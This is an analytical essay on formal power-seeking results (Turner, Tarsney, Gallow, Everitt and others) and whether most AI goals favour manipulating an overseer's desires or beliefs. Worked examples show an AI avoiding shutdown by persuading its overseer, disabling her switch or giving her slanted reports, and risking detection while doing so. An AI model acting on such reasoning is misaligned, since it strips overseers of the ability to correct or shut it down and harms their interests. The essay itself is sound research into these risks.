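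The AI needn't be optimal either. The choice is retargetable in nine ways, in the sense of Turner and Tadepalli: for any goal that makes $m_0$ strictly best, the nine possible swaps of $m_0$'s reward with that of another plan give nine different goals that favour influence. A ratio of at least nine to one therefore holds for the large class of procedures that depend only on expected utilities. Some of these procedures favour influence even more strongly. An AI that draws two of the ten plans at random and takes the better one will leave the overseer alone at most a fifth of the time, even if its goal ranks $m_0$ highest, because it usually won't have drawn that plan.

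Nine goals in ten favour influence, but they favour different uses of it. Suppose $m_4$ is complete devotion to the AI. Only one goal in ten makes $m_4$ the best outcome, the same share as for $m_0$. Most goals give the AI a reason to become the adviser, so that incentive is convergent, while only one in ten gives it a reason to instil a given desire in her. An AI that followed the example would seek the ability to decide what its overseer wants, but the theorem does not imply that it would make her obedient.

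### The argument in steps

The example is an instance of a general argument, which can be written out as follows.

1. Mental states are states: what an overseer wants and believes can be part of the environment's state.
2. The goals in the count attach rewards to these combined states, and every rearrangement of the rewards has equal weight.
3. If the AI leaves the overseer alone, she ends up in one lasting mental state, or in one of a few.
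4. If the AI gains influence, it can settle her in any of a larger set of lasting mental states. These differ in what she wants, and they include a relabelled copy of the smaller set.
5. No other long-run outcome that could be uniquely best shares a state with either set.
6. Therefore, for most goals, the best long-run outcome is in the larger set.
7. The AI can reach the larger set only by gaining influence, and the smaller set only by leaving her alone.
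8. Therefore most goals favour control over overseers' goals.

Theorem 6.13 justifies only the inference to step 6, and everything else needs separate support. Step 1 is a modelling choice. Step 2 counts goals as the theorem does, but here that means a goal can reward an overseer's desires for their own sake. A goal only about the outside world would give all ten outcomes in the example the same reward. Steps 3 and 4 are factual claims about people and what an AI can do to them, which the example stipulated. The phrase "what she wants" in step 4 also matters, because if the nine mental states differed only in beliefs, the conclusion would be about control over what overseers believe.

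Step 7 is easy to overlook, but the argument needs it to get from an outcome to an action. The favourable case is one where each action leads to its own separate set of long-run outcomes, so an agent can reach the larger set only by taking the action that leads there. Turner and colleagues think such cases are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

In the example, the AI had only one chance to choose between leaving the overseer alone and becoming her adviser. Now suppose it can leave her alone today and still become her adviser tomorrow. The long-run outcomes are the same ten, and nine goals in ten still end with her in one of $m_1$ to $m_9$. But leaving her alone today is now optimal for every goal, since an AI that cares only about its long-run average loses nothing by waiting. Becoming her adviser today is optimal for only nine goals in ten, because the AI can't then get back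 to $m_0$. More goals therefore favour leaving her alone as a first move, even though the same share still favour changing her mental state in the long run. This reversal is fragile. An AI that discounts the future even slightly would rather not spend an extra step with the overseer in a mental state it ranks lower, so for the same nine goals in ten, a sufficiently patient one would become her adviser at once.

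### Avoiding shutdown by way of the overseer

A second argument reaches the same conclusion without assuming that the AI has goals about anyone's mind. For most goals, a patient AI avoids shutdown. Whether it keeps running depends on its overseer's decision, which depends on what she wants and believes. So most goals seem to give the AI a reason to influence her.

The first of these claims is Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown. The last step is the problem, because they warn that Theorem 6.13 establishes where patient agents tend to end up, but not which actions those agents tend to take to get there.

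Suppose an overseer is going to switch an AI off unless something changes. The AI can persuade her not to, disable the switch, or do such good work that she decides to keep it. After any of these, it can settle into any of three permanent jobs. With shutdown, that makes four lasting outcomes, so three quarters of goals (leaving ties aside) favour avoiding shutdown. All three methods are optimal for each of those goals, because an AI that cares only about the long run is indifferent between a minute of persuasion and ten years of good work if both lead to the same job. Theorem 6.13 can't show that most goals favour one method over another, because all three can lead to the same outcomes.

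A model that includes the overseer's mind would probably keep a record of the method. An overseer whom the AI has talked round is in a different mental state from one who is pleased with its work, and different again from one who has found that her switch doesn't work. If these differences last, there are nine outcomes in which the AI survives, three for each method, along with the one in which it doesn't:

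| What the AI does | Lasting outcomes | Share of goals for which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Lets her switch it off | 1 | 1 in 10 |
| Persuades her | 3 | 3 in 10 |
| Disables the switch | 3 | 3 in 10 |
| Does good work | 3 | 3 in 10 |

Nine goals in ten now favour survival, but persuasion is optimal for only three in ten. No method is optimal for more goals than another, since the swap works equally well in both directions. Six goals in ten favour influence if the the definition includes fair means, because good work also changes the overseer's mind. That would be little reason for alarm.

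If an AI's goal depends only on whether it keeps running, it will favour the most reliable method of doing so. In the earlier example, the overseer renewed the AI's permission with probability 0.66 after reading a slanted report, whereas altering the settings kept the permission in place with certainty. An AI whose only goal was to keep its permission would alter the settings and have no need to mislead her. If engineers then put the settings out of its reach, the slanted report would become its best option. Protecting a switch can therefore lead an AI to try to influence the person who controls it instead of tampering with the switch. The second route is most convincing when the AI can survive only by influencing what the overseer thinks. Even then, the AI wouldn't necessarily deceive her, because in another environment the most reliable way to keep her approval might be to deserve it.

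The route also assumes that the overseer would otherwise choose shutdown. If she was going to keep the AI running anyway, only an AI that preferred to stop would have a reason to influence her. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AIs whose only final goal is shutdown. They argue that their proposal can overcome an objection from Soares and colleagues that such AIs would manipulate people into shutting them down.

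The objection suggests that influence over the decision may be useful to more goals than survival is. Suppose the overseer would otherwise be as likely to keep the AI as to switch it off. If the AI could sway her reliably and without any drawback, and its goal concerned only whether it was running, influence would double its chance of getting whichever result it preferred. This argument doesn't require counting goals, but it depends on the overseer being undecided and easy to sway.

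### More POWER without a better plan

Appealing to POWER does not close the gap in the second route. An AI with influence over its overseer can do more things, so influence raises its POWER. But despite its title, Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* shows in an appendix (Proposition B.4) that an action can tend to seek more POWER than an alternative, for most distributions over goals, without tending to be optimal.

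The proof uses the small environment described earlier, in which going to the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. That state gives access to everything worth reaching from the other one, so it has at least as much POWER at $\gamma=1$ for every distribution over goals. If the action leading to it also tended to be optimal, it would have to be optimal at least as often as the other action when the rewards are independent and uniform. This is because shuffling such rewards leaves their distribution unchanged, which makes that distribution the only member of its orbit. But with those rewards the action is optimal only half as often as the other one, which is a contradiction.

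In a version with an overseer, an AI can immediately start a job she has assigned. It can stay in that job for ever or move on to any of eight other permanent jobs. Alternatively, it can first spend a step becoming her trusted adviser. It can then remain her adviser for ever, or leave to start the assigned job, with the same options as before. Becoming her adviser adds a tenth lasting outcome and rules out none of the other nine. With uniform rewards and $\gamma$ very close to 1, the AI's POWER is about 0.91 as an adviser and 0.90 in the assigned job. But becoming her adviser is optimal only for the one goal in ten that ranks the adviser's position above all the jobs, because for the other nine it delays reaching a better outcome.

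The first example had the same number of lasting outcomes, and influence led to higher POWER there too, but nine goals in ten favoured it because leaving the overseer alone meant giving up nine outcomes for good. In this example, the AI gives up only one outcome by leaving the overseer alone, and it reaches the rest sooner. Turner and colleagues explain the divergence by comparing POWER to a mean and the probability of being optimal to a median. A small average gain can raise POWER even though most goals are better served by going straight to what they reward.

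On AXRP, Turner gave a more everyday example of a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place, and who could reach that place too by first spending an extra step on an upgrade. The upgrade increases the person's power a little, but most people who want to be somewhere will just go there.

Whether influence over a real overseer is more like the upgrade or the fork depends on the job. An AI gains little by changing its overseer's mind if she already allows nearly everything it might want to do, but if she restricts it tightly, most of its possible outcomes may require her consent.

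### Manipulation as a route to control

Turner himself has used another person's attitude as a mild example of the theorems. In the AXRP interview he imagined someone who is about to go shopping and can phone a friend, either to ask for a lift or to say "I hate you, get out of my life." After the rude call, the shopper can still do everything the polite call would have allowed, except get driven around. The options after the polite call therefore contain a copy of the options after the rude one, and by Proposition 6.9 most goals favour politeness at every discount rate. This means most goals favour keeping the friend's goodwill, which is a mental state. But the shopper keeps it just by not being rude, which is far from controlling what the friend wants.

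He expected worse from a powerful AI. He argued that people already compete for power because it is useful for so many goals, so there are unlikely to be easy ways of getting more that nobody has tried. Many of the straightforward ways for an AI to gain power would then involve taking it from people. This was an informal judgement. The formal work he described, done with Jacob Stavrianos, covered only multiplayer games in which the payoffs add up to a constant. The players' power in such games adds up to at least that constant, and equals it only when no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Two bad chess players both have the power to win, because the other plays badly. By the same reasoning, an AI has more power when its overseer is easy to fool, even before it has done anything to her.

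Turner comes closest to the argument about overseers in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, where he writes as TurnTrout. ("VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose axioms describe an agent with consistent preferences over gambles.) He calls an AI corrigible if it lets people change its policy and has no incentive to manipulate them. In his model, an AI receives its reward at the end of ten steps, according to where it finishes. People will correct it after the first step unless it disables the correction. A corrected AI has to finish at A, while an uncorrected one can finish at A, B or C. If the reward can depend on whether the AI has been corrected, there are four distinguishable endings, only one of which involves correction. Allowing correction is therefore strictly optimal for at most a quarter of every orbit.

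The model assumes that people will make the same correction whatever the AI does first, but TurnTrout also considers the case where the correction can vary with the AI's behaviour. Some available correction is then more likely to suit the AI's original goal, so most goals give the AI less reason to prevent correction. But the AI now has a reason to steer people towards the correction it prefers. He concludes that manipulating people in this way may be useful for most goals. This conclusion is rightly tentative, because the fractions he proves are about disabling correction, and he doesn't calculate any for manipulation.

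One commenter on the post pointed out that rewarding an AI more for ending up corrected would lead it to manipulate people into correcting it when they otherwise wouldn't have. Shutdown-seeking AIs have the same problem with shutdown. Another commenter imagined a person who is going to correct the AI at the second step anyway. At the first step, the AI could manipulate the person into making the correction and then erase the memory of the manipulation, leaving everything exactly as it would have been. An AI that judges only final results would rate manipulating and not manipulating the person equally, and might do either.

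TurnTrout agreed that manipulation is still "weakly optimal" in his model, meaning that no other plan beats it, although honest plans may do equally well. He added that his method of penalising an AI for changing its ability to achieve other goals doesn't have this problem, which is more hopeful than what he told AXRP about it. Under the theorems, the commenter's case is a tie, so it doesn't add to the number of goals that favour manipulation, but an AI with such a goal would have no reason to avoid manipulation.

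## What changes if the AI's goal concerns only the outside world?

An AI that manages a warehouse might care only about what is in the warehouse. If each state combines a world state $w$ with an overseer's desires $d$ and beliefs $b$, a goal of this kind has the form

$$R(w,d,b)=r(w).$$

If the AI's goal concerns only the outside world, two states that differ only in what the overseer wants or believes get the same reward. This rules out many of the swaps the theorems depend on.

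### Swaps that change the subject

Suppose the warehouse can be full or empty, and the overseer can be in mental state $m_0$ or $m_1$. A goal gives reward 1 for a full warehouse and 0 for an empty one, whatever her mental state. A single swap, between the rewards for "full, $m_0$" and "empty, $m_1$", produces a goal that gives 1 when she is in $m_1$ and 0 when she is in $m_0$, whether the warehouse is full or empty.

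Turner and Tadepalli require every swapped goal to stay within the set of permitted goals, so this swap is unavailable if the set contains only goals about the outside world. The remaining swaps exchange whole world states, moving the rewards for "full" to "empty" in both mental states at once.

In the earlier example, where nine goals in ten favoured becoming the overseer's adviser, the world state never changed. An AI whose goal concerns only the outside world is therefore indifferent between influencing her and leaving her alone. The theorem's inequality still holds, but only because no such goal favours either option.

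Turner and Tadepalli use a similar restriction in one of their analyses of Montezuma's Revenge. The reward is a fixed amount for each key, sword, torch or amulet in the player's inventory, so two screens with the same inventory get the same reward however different they look. Permutations rearrange these four weights instead of the rewards of all possible screens. Leaving the first room can increase the reward because there are different items elsewhere, and the number of new screens doesn't matter. Likewise, if an AI's goal concerns only the outside world, influence over human preferences can help only by making different world outcomes available.

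### A path through the overseer's mind

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a general test for whether an agent could have a reason to control something. They draw a diagram that includes the agent's decision and its utility, with arrows from causes to effects. They then imagine that the decision could affect a variable $X$ while everything else stayed as it would be under an optimal policy. The agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on $X$ if this would change its expected utility, whichever optimal policy it follows.

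They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the utility. Without a chain from the decision to $X$, the agent can't change $X$, and without one from $X$ to the utility, changing $X$ doesn't affect how well the agent does.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system could benefit from making the user more emotional and therefore more predictable. They suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but the system no longer gains from that.

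An AI with a goal about the outside world can advance that goal by influencing its overseer only if its action changes her mental state, that change affects her decision, and her decision affects the world. If her decisions make no difference to the outcomes the AI cares about, it has no reason to influence her.

The test is deliberately coarse. A chain exists whenever the overseer can forbid something, even if she would never forbid what this AI wants. Everitt and colleagues note that their results don't show how strong one incentive is relative to another, because that comparison requires numbers.

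### Ten outcomes, four of them permitted

Suppose a patient AI could bring about any of ten lasting outcomes in the outside world, but its overseer permits only four. If the AI influences her first, she will permit all ten. Influence costs nothing, and her mental state carries no reward of its own. The rewards of the ten outcomes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. (The example is invented, and its figures follow from these assumptions.)

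The best of $n$ such rewards averages $n/(n+1)$. The AI can therefore expect $4/5=0.80$ without influence and $10/11\approx0.909$ with it, an average gain of about 0.11. Each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so the overseer forbids the best one 60% of the time. In those cases the AI gains about 0.18 on average, and otherwise it gains nothing.

If she permits nine outcomes instead, she forbids the best one only 10% of the time, and the average gain falls to about 0.009. In general, if she permits $k$ outcomes out of $N$, the average gain is

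$$\frac{N}{N+1}-\frac{k}{k+1}=\frac{N-k}{(N+1)(k+1)}.$$

Going from four permitted outcomes to nine divides the share of goals that favour influence by six and the average gain from influence by twelve. The gain shrinks more because an AI with nine permitted outcomes usually has a very good one among them, so it loses little when its favourite is forbidden.

The 60% figure holds even without uniform rewards. For any goal that ranks the ten outcomes without ties, a forbidden outcome ranks first in six in ten members of the orbit. The size of the gain varies with the rewards. If an AI values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, influence raises its average best reward from 0.4 to 1. If it values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1, it gains nothing, because at least three of the permitted outcomes are already worth 1.

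An AI that knows its own goal also doesn't need all ten permissions, only the one for its favourite outcome. As with the adviser, for most goals it helps to be able to change the overseer's mind, but the change that helps depends on the goal. The AI is also indifferent between all the mental states in which she would give that permission. She might falsely believe that the outcome is safe, have come to like it, or have heard a good argument and realised that she was wrong to forbid it.

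### What a cost does

Influencing the overseer takes time and resources that the AI could have used to pursue its goal. Suppose this reduces its reward by a fixed amount. For the four goals in ten where influence made no difference, leaving the overseer alone is now strictly better. For the other six, influence is better only if the forbidden outcome's reward exceeds that of the best permitted outcome by more than this amount.

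With four permitted outcomes, a cost of about 0.04 is enough to divide goals evenly. At a cost of 0.1, most goals are against influence, unless she permits very little:

| Outcomes she permits | Goals whose best outcome she forbids | Average gain before cost | Goals that favour influence at a cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.41 | 80% |
| 4 | 60% | 0.11 | 38% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.009 | 3.5% |
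| 10 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

An AI would compare the cost of influence with the gain under its own goal, not with the average gain across goals. With four permitted outcomes, the average gain is only slightly above 0.1, yet at that cost influence is still worthwhile for 38% of goals, because their gains are well above the average.

### Power as a set of lotteries

These figures rely on an assumption about how rewards are distributed. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney proves results under much weaker assumptions. He uses decision trees that branch at the agent's choices and at chance events, and end in final outcomes. Each strategy for a tree produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent maximises expected utility, and only the final outcomes have utility. If those outcomes are states of the outside world, the framework is well suited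 to an AI whose goal concerns only that world.

Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goal with a "randomly generated" utility function. Its distribution must treat all outcomes alike, so swapping utilities between outcomes never changes the probability. The distribution also can't rule out any region of possible utility functions, however small, and must give probability zero to indifference between all outcomes. A "random agent" has such a utility function and breaks ties at random.

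He then compares two positions in a tree by the sets of lotteries that the agent can obtain from each, and proves how a random agent will choose between them:

| The first position has more power if | A random agent |
|---|---|
| its set contains every lottery in the second and at least one more (inclusion) | is more likely to choose it, but not certain to |
| the second set lies wholly in its interior, away from the boundary (interiority) | is certain to choose it |
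| its set contains a relabelled copy of the second and at least one more lottery (permuted inclusion) | is at least as likely to choose it as the other |
| a relabelled copy of the second set lies wholly in its interior (permuted interiority) | is more likely to choose it, but not certain to |

Without influence, the AI can obtain any mixture of the four permitted outcomes, and with influence, any mixture of all ten, so inclusion applies directly. Whatever is best in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so the AI never does better by leaving the overseer alone. Any lottery that only influence makes available is better, under some goals, than everything in the smaller set, and those goals have positive probability under Tarsney's assumptions. A random agent is therefore more likely to influence the overseer than to leave her alone. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes without ties, it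 influences her 80% of the time: in the 60% of cases where that helps, and in half of the 40% where it makes no difference. With nine permitted outcomes, the figure is 55%, of which 45 percentage points come from cases where influence makes no difference.

Interiority fails in this example because the AI can already obtain some outcomes with certainty. It could hold if the overseer were unreliable. Suppose she permits everything, but one time in ten she makes a mistake that produces one of the ten outcomes at random, and the AI could prevent this by influencing her. If influencing her had no downside, the AI would then benefit from it under every goal that ranks some outcomes above others. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average gain is about 0.04, more than four times the gain from influencing a reliable overseer who forbids one outcome.

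One objection to such results is that they are trivial, since gaining an ability without giving anything up can't leave an agent worse off. Tarsney quotes a version of this objection from the philosopher Gallow, which concerns a slightly different definition of power. He replies that his results also bear on what an agent would give up for power. He imagines a choice between a weaker position and a gamble that probably leads to a stronger one but might lead to a bad outcome. If the stronger position has more power in the sense of interiority, every agent with a non-uniform utility function will take the gamble when the risk is small enough. If it has more power only in the sense of inclusion, some agents will take the gamble and others won't accept any risk.

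In the ten-outcome example, the bad outcome might be that the overseer catches the AI trying to influence her and shuts it down, which gives the AI a reward of 0. If this happens with probability $p$, the share of goals for which trying is the better choice is $0.6(1-p)^4$. A 5% risk lowers the share to 49%, and a 10% risk lowers it to 39%.

### When influence closes off options too

Tarsney concedes that inclusion and interiority are very demanding, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose influencing the overseer takes a week, and one of the four permitted outcomes has a deadline before then. Influencing her would make nine outcomes available, but not the one with the deadline. Among goals that rank no two outcomes equally, influencing her is better for six in ten, leaving her alone is better for one in ten, and the choice makes no difference for three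 in ten.

Permuted inclusion covers this case, since swapping the outcome with the deadline for a forbidden one turns the four permitted outcomes into a subset of the nine. But it guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose influence as not. Tarsney uses an example to show why it can't guarantee more. An agent chooses between a single lottery, which gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a pair of lotteries, which offers either 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first lottery in the pair is the single lottery with two outcomes swapped, and the second is an extra option. Yet an agent prefers the single lottery whenever it values the first outcome above the second, which is true of exactly half of all random agents, so the extra option doesn't make the pair more likely to be chosen.

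Tarsney proves that no definition of power that ranks all positions can always predict which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof adapts easily to an overseer with ten possible outcomes. One method of influence lets the AI get her to rule out any one outcome, after which the other nine are equally likely. Another method lets it get her to favour any one outcome, which then has probability 1/4 while each of the others has probability 1/12.

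An AI that is satisfied with every outcome except one prefers the first method, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An AI that is satisfied with only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it 1/4 instead of 1/9. Tarsney's assumptions allow either kind of goal to have nearly all the probability, so neither method can count as more powerful for every random agent. The assumptions therefore don't determine which kind of influence an AI would seek, even when they imply that it would seek some.

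### Overseers who defer and overseers who disagree

Tarsney also describes a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if anyone suggested something else, the rest would agree. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, in the sense that each could get any possible order just by asking. They can all have this power at once because Tarsney defines power relative to how the others are actually disposed to behave. If two of them insisted on different toppings, they couldn't both succeed.

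An overseer who defers to an AI on everything is like one of these friends. The AI can already reach all ten outcomes, so influencing her adds none, whether or not she likes what it chooses. But she has removed the AI's reason to influence her by giving up in advance what it might have sought.

Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. He leaves the formal study of this to others. Turner and Stavrianos studied one extreme, games with a constant total payoff, where a player can gain only at the others' expense. Stavrianos suspects that players with identical rewards are at the other extreme, where everyone can have as much power as in their own best case.

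The ten outcomes show how much the overseer herself stands to lose. Suppose she also has independent uniform rewards for them and permits the four she likes best. The AI then picks its favourite from those four or, if it has influenced her, from all ten. Her loss is measured here by what she wanted before the AI influenced her:

| The AI's goal | Best outcome forbidden | AI's average gain | Her average loss |
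|---|---|---|---|
| Same as hers | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated to hers | 60% | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Opposite to hers | 100% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

When the goals are unrelated, the human loses two and a half times as much as the AI gains. If she permits nine outcomes and forbids only the one she likes least, the AI gains 0.009 and she loses about 0.045, which is five times as much. A weak incentive for the AI can therefore come with a much larger loss for her, even if the AI isn't hostile.

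The prediction that most goals favour influencing human preferences is most plausible when the AI's goal concerns only the outside world, because the AI then doesn't need to care about anyone's mind. The prediction still requires an overseer who forbids much of what an AI might aim for, and influence that opens those options without closing many others. The AI must also give up less by influencing the overseer than it gains, and less than it would by achieving its goal any other way.

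Her permission also has to be the obstacle. If a second reviewer forbids the same six outcomes, winning over the first achieves nothing by itself. Tarsney makes a similar point about a world with many powerful parties. Seeking power there is usually risky and means giving up other things, so knowing that power is generally useful may be little help in predicting what an AI will do. Near-absolute power is the exception, unless getting it requires giving up a great deal or the agent can already expect to do very well without it.

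The AI must also have no objection to influencing people. An AI whose goal has the form $r(w)$ can't have the scruples that stop Thorstad's money-seekers from robbing banks, because its goal doesn't depend on how it gets an outcome or what happens in the overseer's mind along the way. Tarsney allows that other agents might be averse to seeking power, but suggests that aversion is no more likely than attraction if we know nothing about an agent's goals, so such agents might still choose power more often than not.

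## Does the result depend on how mental states are counted?

The number of mental states an AI's overseer could be in matters a great deal if goals can reward mental states directly, but not if the AI's goal concerns only the outside world. In the adviser example, ninety-nine goals in a hundred would have favoured influence if there had been a hundred mental states instead of ten. The number doesn't follow from the theorems, so whoever builds the model has to choose it.

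### A million states of mind

Suppose a model describes a person by twenty yes-or-no attitudes, such as whether she trusts the AI and whether she likes jazz. That gives $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ mental states. The AI has to choose once and for all between two futures. In one, the person is still there and the AI can settle her permanently in any of these states. In the other, she is gone, and the AI can put the resources she needed to any of 1,000 lasting uses. (This example and the other calculations about overseers below apply the published results to invented cases.)

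Theorem 6.13 applies because the million outcomes contain a relabelled copy of the thousand. Among goals that rank the outcomes without ties, 99.9% favour keeping the person. Adding one such person to any part of the environment multiplies the number of lasting outcomes there by about a million, but only if the AI can influence her. Otherwise she ends up in the same mental state whatever the AI does, and adds nothing to the count.

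If the modeller gives the person ten attitudes instead of twenty, she has 1,024 mental states, and the goals divide almost evenly between keeping her and removing her. With nine attitudes, she has 512 mental states, and two thirds of goals favour removing her. The modeller can also change the result by dividing the alternative more finely. A panel of twenty switches has as many settings as a person with twenty attitudes has mental states. With twenty-one switches, two thirds of goals would favour replacing her with the panel.

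If the million mental states are counted literally, an AI would have a reason to keep other agents around under most goals, which seems to go against the conjecture by Turner and colleagues that power-seeking harms them. But under very few goals would it have a reason to leave a person alone, since she would have reached only one of the million states by herself. Being kept so that an AI can rearrange what she wants would also be to her detriment. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents behaved helpfully when they maximised a human's "empowerment", a measure of how much the human's own actions can affect the future, but in this example the million options belong to the AI.

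The finer division also makes the choice less important to the AI. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of 1,000 outcomes has a reward of 0.999 on average, and the best of a million can't exceed 1. Keeping the person is better under nearly every goal, but the average gain is only about 0.001.

Tarsney's framework also depends on how outcomes are divided. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* he notes that absolute power is arguably impossible if outcomes are distinguished finely enough, but replies that near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. What counts as near-absolute, however, also depends on the division. An AI that can set any one of the twenty attitudes with 95% reliability has near-absolute power over whether its overseer trusts it, but only a 36% chance of getting all twenty right if its successes are independent.

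### Would removing people leave more options?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we should expect a superintelligent agent called Sia to do if we know nothing about her desires. A desire function assigns each "world" (a complete way things could turn out) a number for how well it satisfies her. Gallow draws these numbers independently from distributions symmetric around the same average, and assumes Sia maximises expected utility.

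How finely to divide worlds is central to the paper. In a "small world" decision, two different acts could lead to the same world. In a "grand world" decision, each world includes a record of what the agent, Sia, chose, so no two acts can lead to the same world. Gallow thinks grand worlds are right for predicting real agents, and notes that Turner and colleagues start from small ones. If Sia most wants to calculate digits of π, she might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to repurpose humanity's atoms, and a model shouldn't rule out that preference in advance.

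The difference shows up in the earlier example of an overseer who permits some of ten outcomes and would permit all ten if influenced. In a small-world model, an outcome is the same whether or not the AI influenced her to get it. In a grand-world model, the two versions have separate, independent rewards. With four permitted outcomes, there are then fourteen worlds, ten of which involve influence:

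| Outcomes she permits | Small worlds: influence is better | Small worlds: no difference | Grand worlds: influence is better | Grand worlds: leaving her alone is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 40% | 71% | 29% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% | 53% | 47% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The finer division of mental states increases the share of goals that favour influence, but it also allows goals that oppose influence, which the coarser division does not.

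For a single decision with no later choices, Gallow proves that Sia is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse, whatever the two acts are. This doesn't make every act equally likely to be her favourite when there are three or more. If the numbers come from normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviation $\sigma$, her expected utility for an act $A$ varies across possible desires with standard deviation

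$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that $A$ leads to world $W$. An act with a certain result has the full standard deviation $\sigma$. An act that could leave a person in any of 1,048,576 mental states with equal probability has a standard deviation of $\sigma/1{,}024$, so its expected utility is nearly always close to the average and is less often the highest. Given two acts with certain results and this one, Sia would choose each of the certain acts about 37.5% of the time and the unpredictable one about 25%. Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision with $n$ acts, none can have a probability below $1/2^{n-1}$, which is also 25% for three acts. So dividing minds finely makes influence less likely if the AI can't predict its results.

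Besides this bias towards leaving less up to chance, Gallow finds two others, one of which is a bias towards keeping one's own desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her take the first prize. If she keeps her desires, she gets the better of two worlds, and if she changes them, she gets a third world. If the values she assigns to the three worlds are all drawn from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better two times in three.

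The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later, which is similar to what the theorems about keeping options open describe. In one example, Sia can take each day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and worlds differ only in her choices and the prize she gets, she waits on the first day under nine in ten of her possible desires. Gallow finds this bias both in agents that commit to a plan at the start and in agents that predict their own later choices.

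None of these biases clearly favours getting rid of people. Humans might threaten Sia's survival, and so her later choices, but she might face very few choices without them, because other agents who deliberate tend to force more decisions on her. Trying to remove them could also leave much to chance, since humanity's response would be hard to predict. People who could alter her desires might still help her to satisfy them, depending on what she wants. Thorstad uses the point about fewer choices against Turner and colleagues' conjecture.

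Gallow adds that a bias towards more choices isn't the same as a bias towards staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death and the same choice again if she survives. Most plans begin with playing, so if Sia commits to a plan at the start, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. A bias towards an act also doesn't make that act likely overall. People asked for a number between one and a billion rarely choose 500,000,000, even though they choose it more often than 456,034.

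Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe. When the AI has an overseer, the effect of the biases depends on what she does. She gives the AI more decisions to make by asking questions and assigning work, but she takes away all its later decisions if she switches it off.

### A log of everything the AI has done

In *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Turner quotes a commenter called ofer, who raised a more general problem about dividing states. In ofer's example, a student records every action they take in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller includes the blog in the state, then according to ofer, every state has the same POWER.

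If the state includes a complete log of actions, different routes can't lead to the same state, because their logs differ. The states then form a tree in which each state has the same number of branches and no branches rejoin. If rewards are independent draws from one distribution, two states with identical trees ahead of them have equal POWER. (In a tree that ends after a fixed number of steps, this holds for states at the same depth, because those nearer the end have fewer choices left.) An unread blog that logs every action therefore removes the tendency to keep options open, even though it doesn't change what the student can do.

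A person's memory of what an AI has done is also a log. Suppose an AI chooses between two actions at each of ten steps, and its overseer remembers every choice. At the first step it can influence her or leave her alone, and at the later steps it chooses between two ordinary ways of doing its job. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible histories, half of which begin with influence. If goals attach rewards to what she remembers at the end, exactly half of the goals without ties favour influence, so there is no tendency towards or away from it. It doesn't matter how strongly the influence affects her, as long as it doesn't change how many histories are possible.

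Suppose the overseer shuts the AI down after step five unless it has influenced her. Leaving her alone at the first step allows only four more choices, so $2^4=16$ histories are possible, compared with 512 if the AI influences her. About 97% of goals therefore favour influence. The difference comes entirely from shutdown. If she shut the AI down after step five only when it had tried to influence her, 97% of goals would favour leaving her alone. ofer accepts that the argument about logs doesn't apply where an agent can lose its ability to affect the environment.

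Even with shutdown, the result depends on how much she remembers:

| What the final state records, apart from whether she shut the AI down | Outcomes with influence | Outcomes without influence | Goals that favour influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the AI's actions | 512 | 16 | 97% |
| The AI's last three actions | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Nothing else | 1 | 1 | 50% |

If the overseer remembers every action, the AI can leave her with more possible memories the longer it runs. If she remembers only three actions, the AI can leave her with any of eight memories whether it runs for five steps or ten, so running longer gives it no advantage.

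### Does the AI's design settle the count?

In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner argues that the results do not depend on subjective modelling choices, though he once agreed that they did. When engineers train an AI, they decide what information it receives as its state and what actions it can output. If what it sees next depends only on its current state and action, these decisions and the environment together determine the MDP. Turner considers the claim that the Pac-Man screen on which a ghost has killed the player is actually five googolplex different states (a googolplex is 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros). He agrees that if this were true, optimal policies would tend to die at once, but he calls the claim "both falsifiable and false".

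In the comments, another reader objected that this only moves the subjective decision to the choice of design. Someone could build a Pac-Man agent that distinguishes just three states: the start, the ghost, and living happily ever after. Going right would then no longer seek power. Turner replied that there needn't be one correct design. To make a prediction, one should consider which designs engineers might use in the given environment and which goals they might give each one, then apply the theorems. He thought it plausible, but didn't claim, that the choice of design wouldn't affect the predictions much in practice.

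That is a good answer for Pac-Man, where the game's code determines which screens are different. It works less well for minds, because an AI doesn't receive a list of its overseer's attitudes. If it receives camera images, the state changes when the overseer swaps a red hat for a blue one, but not when she changes a belief she keeps to herself.

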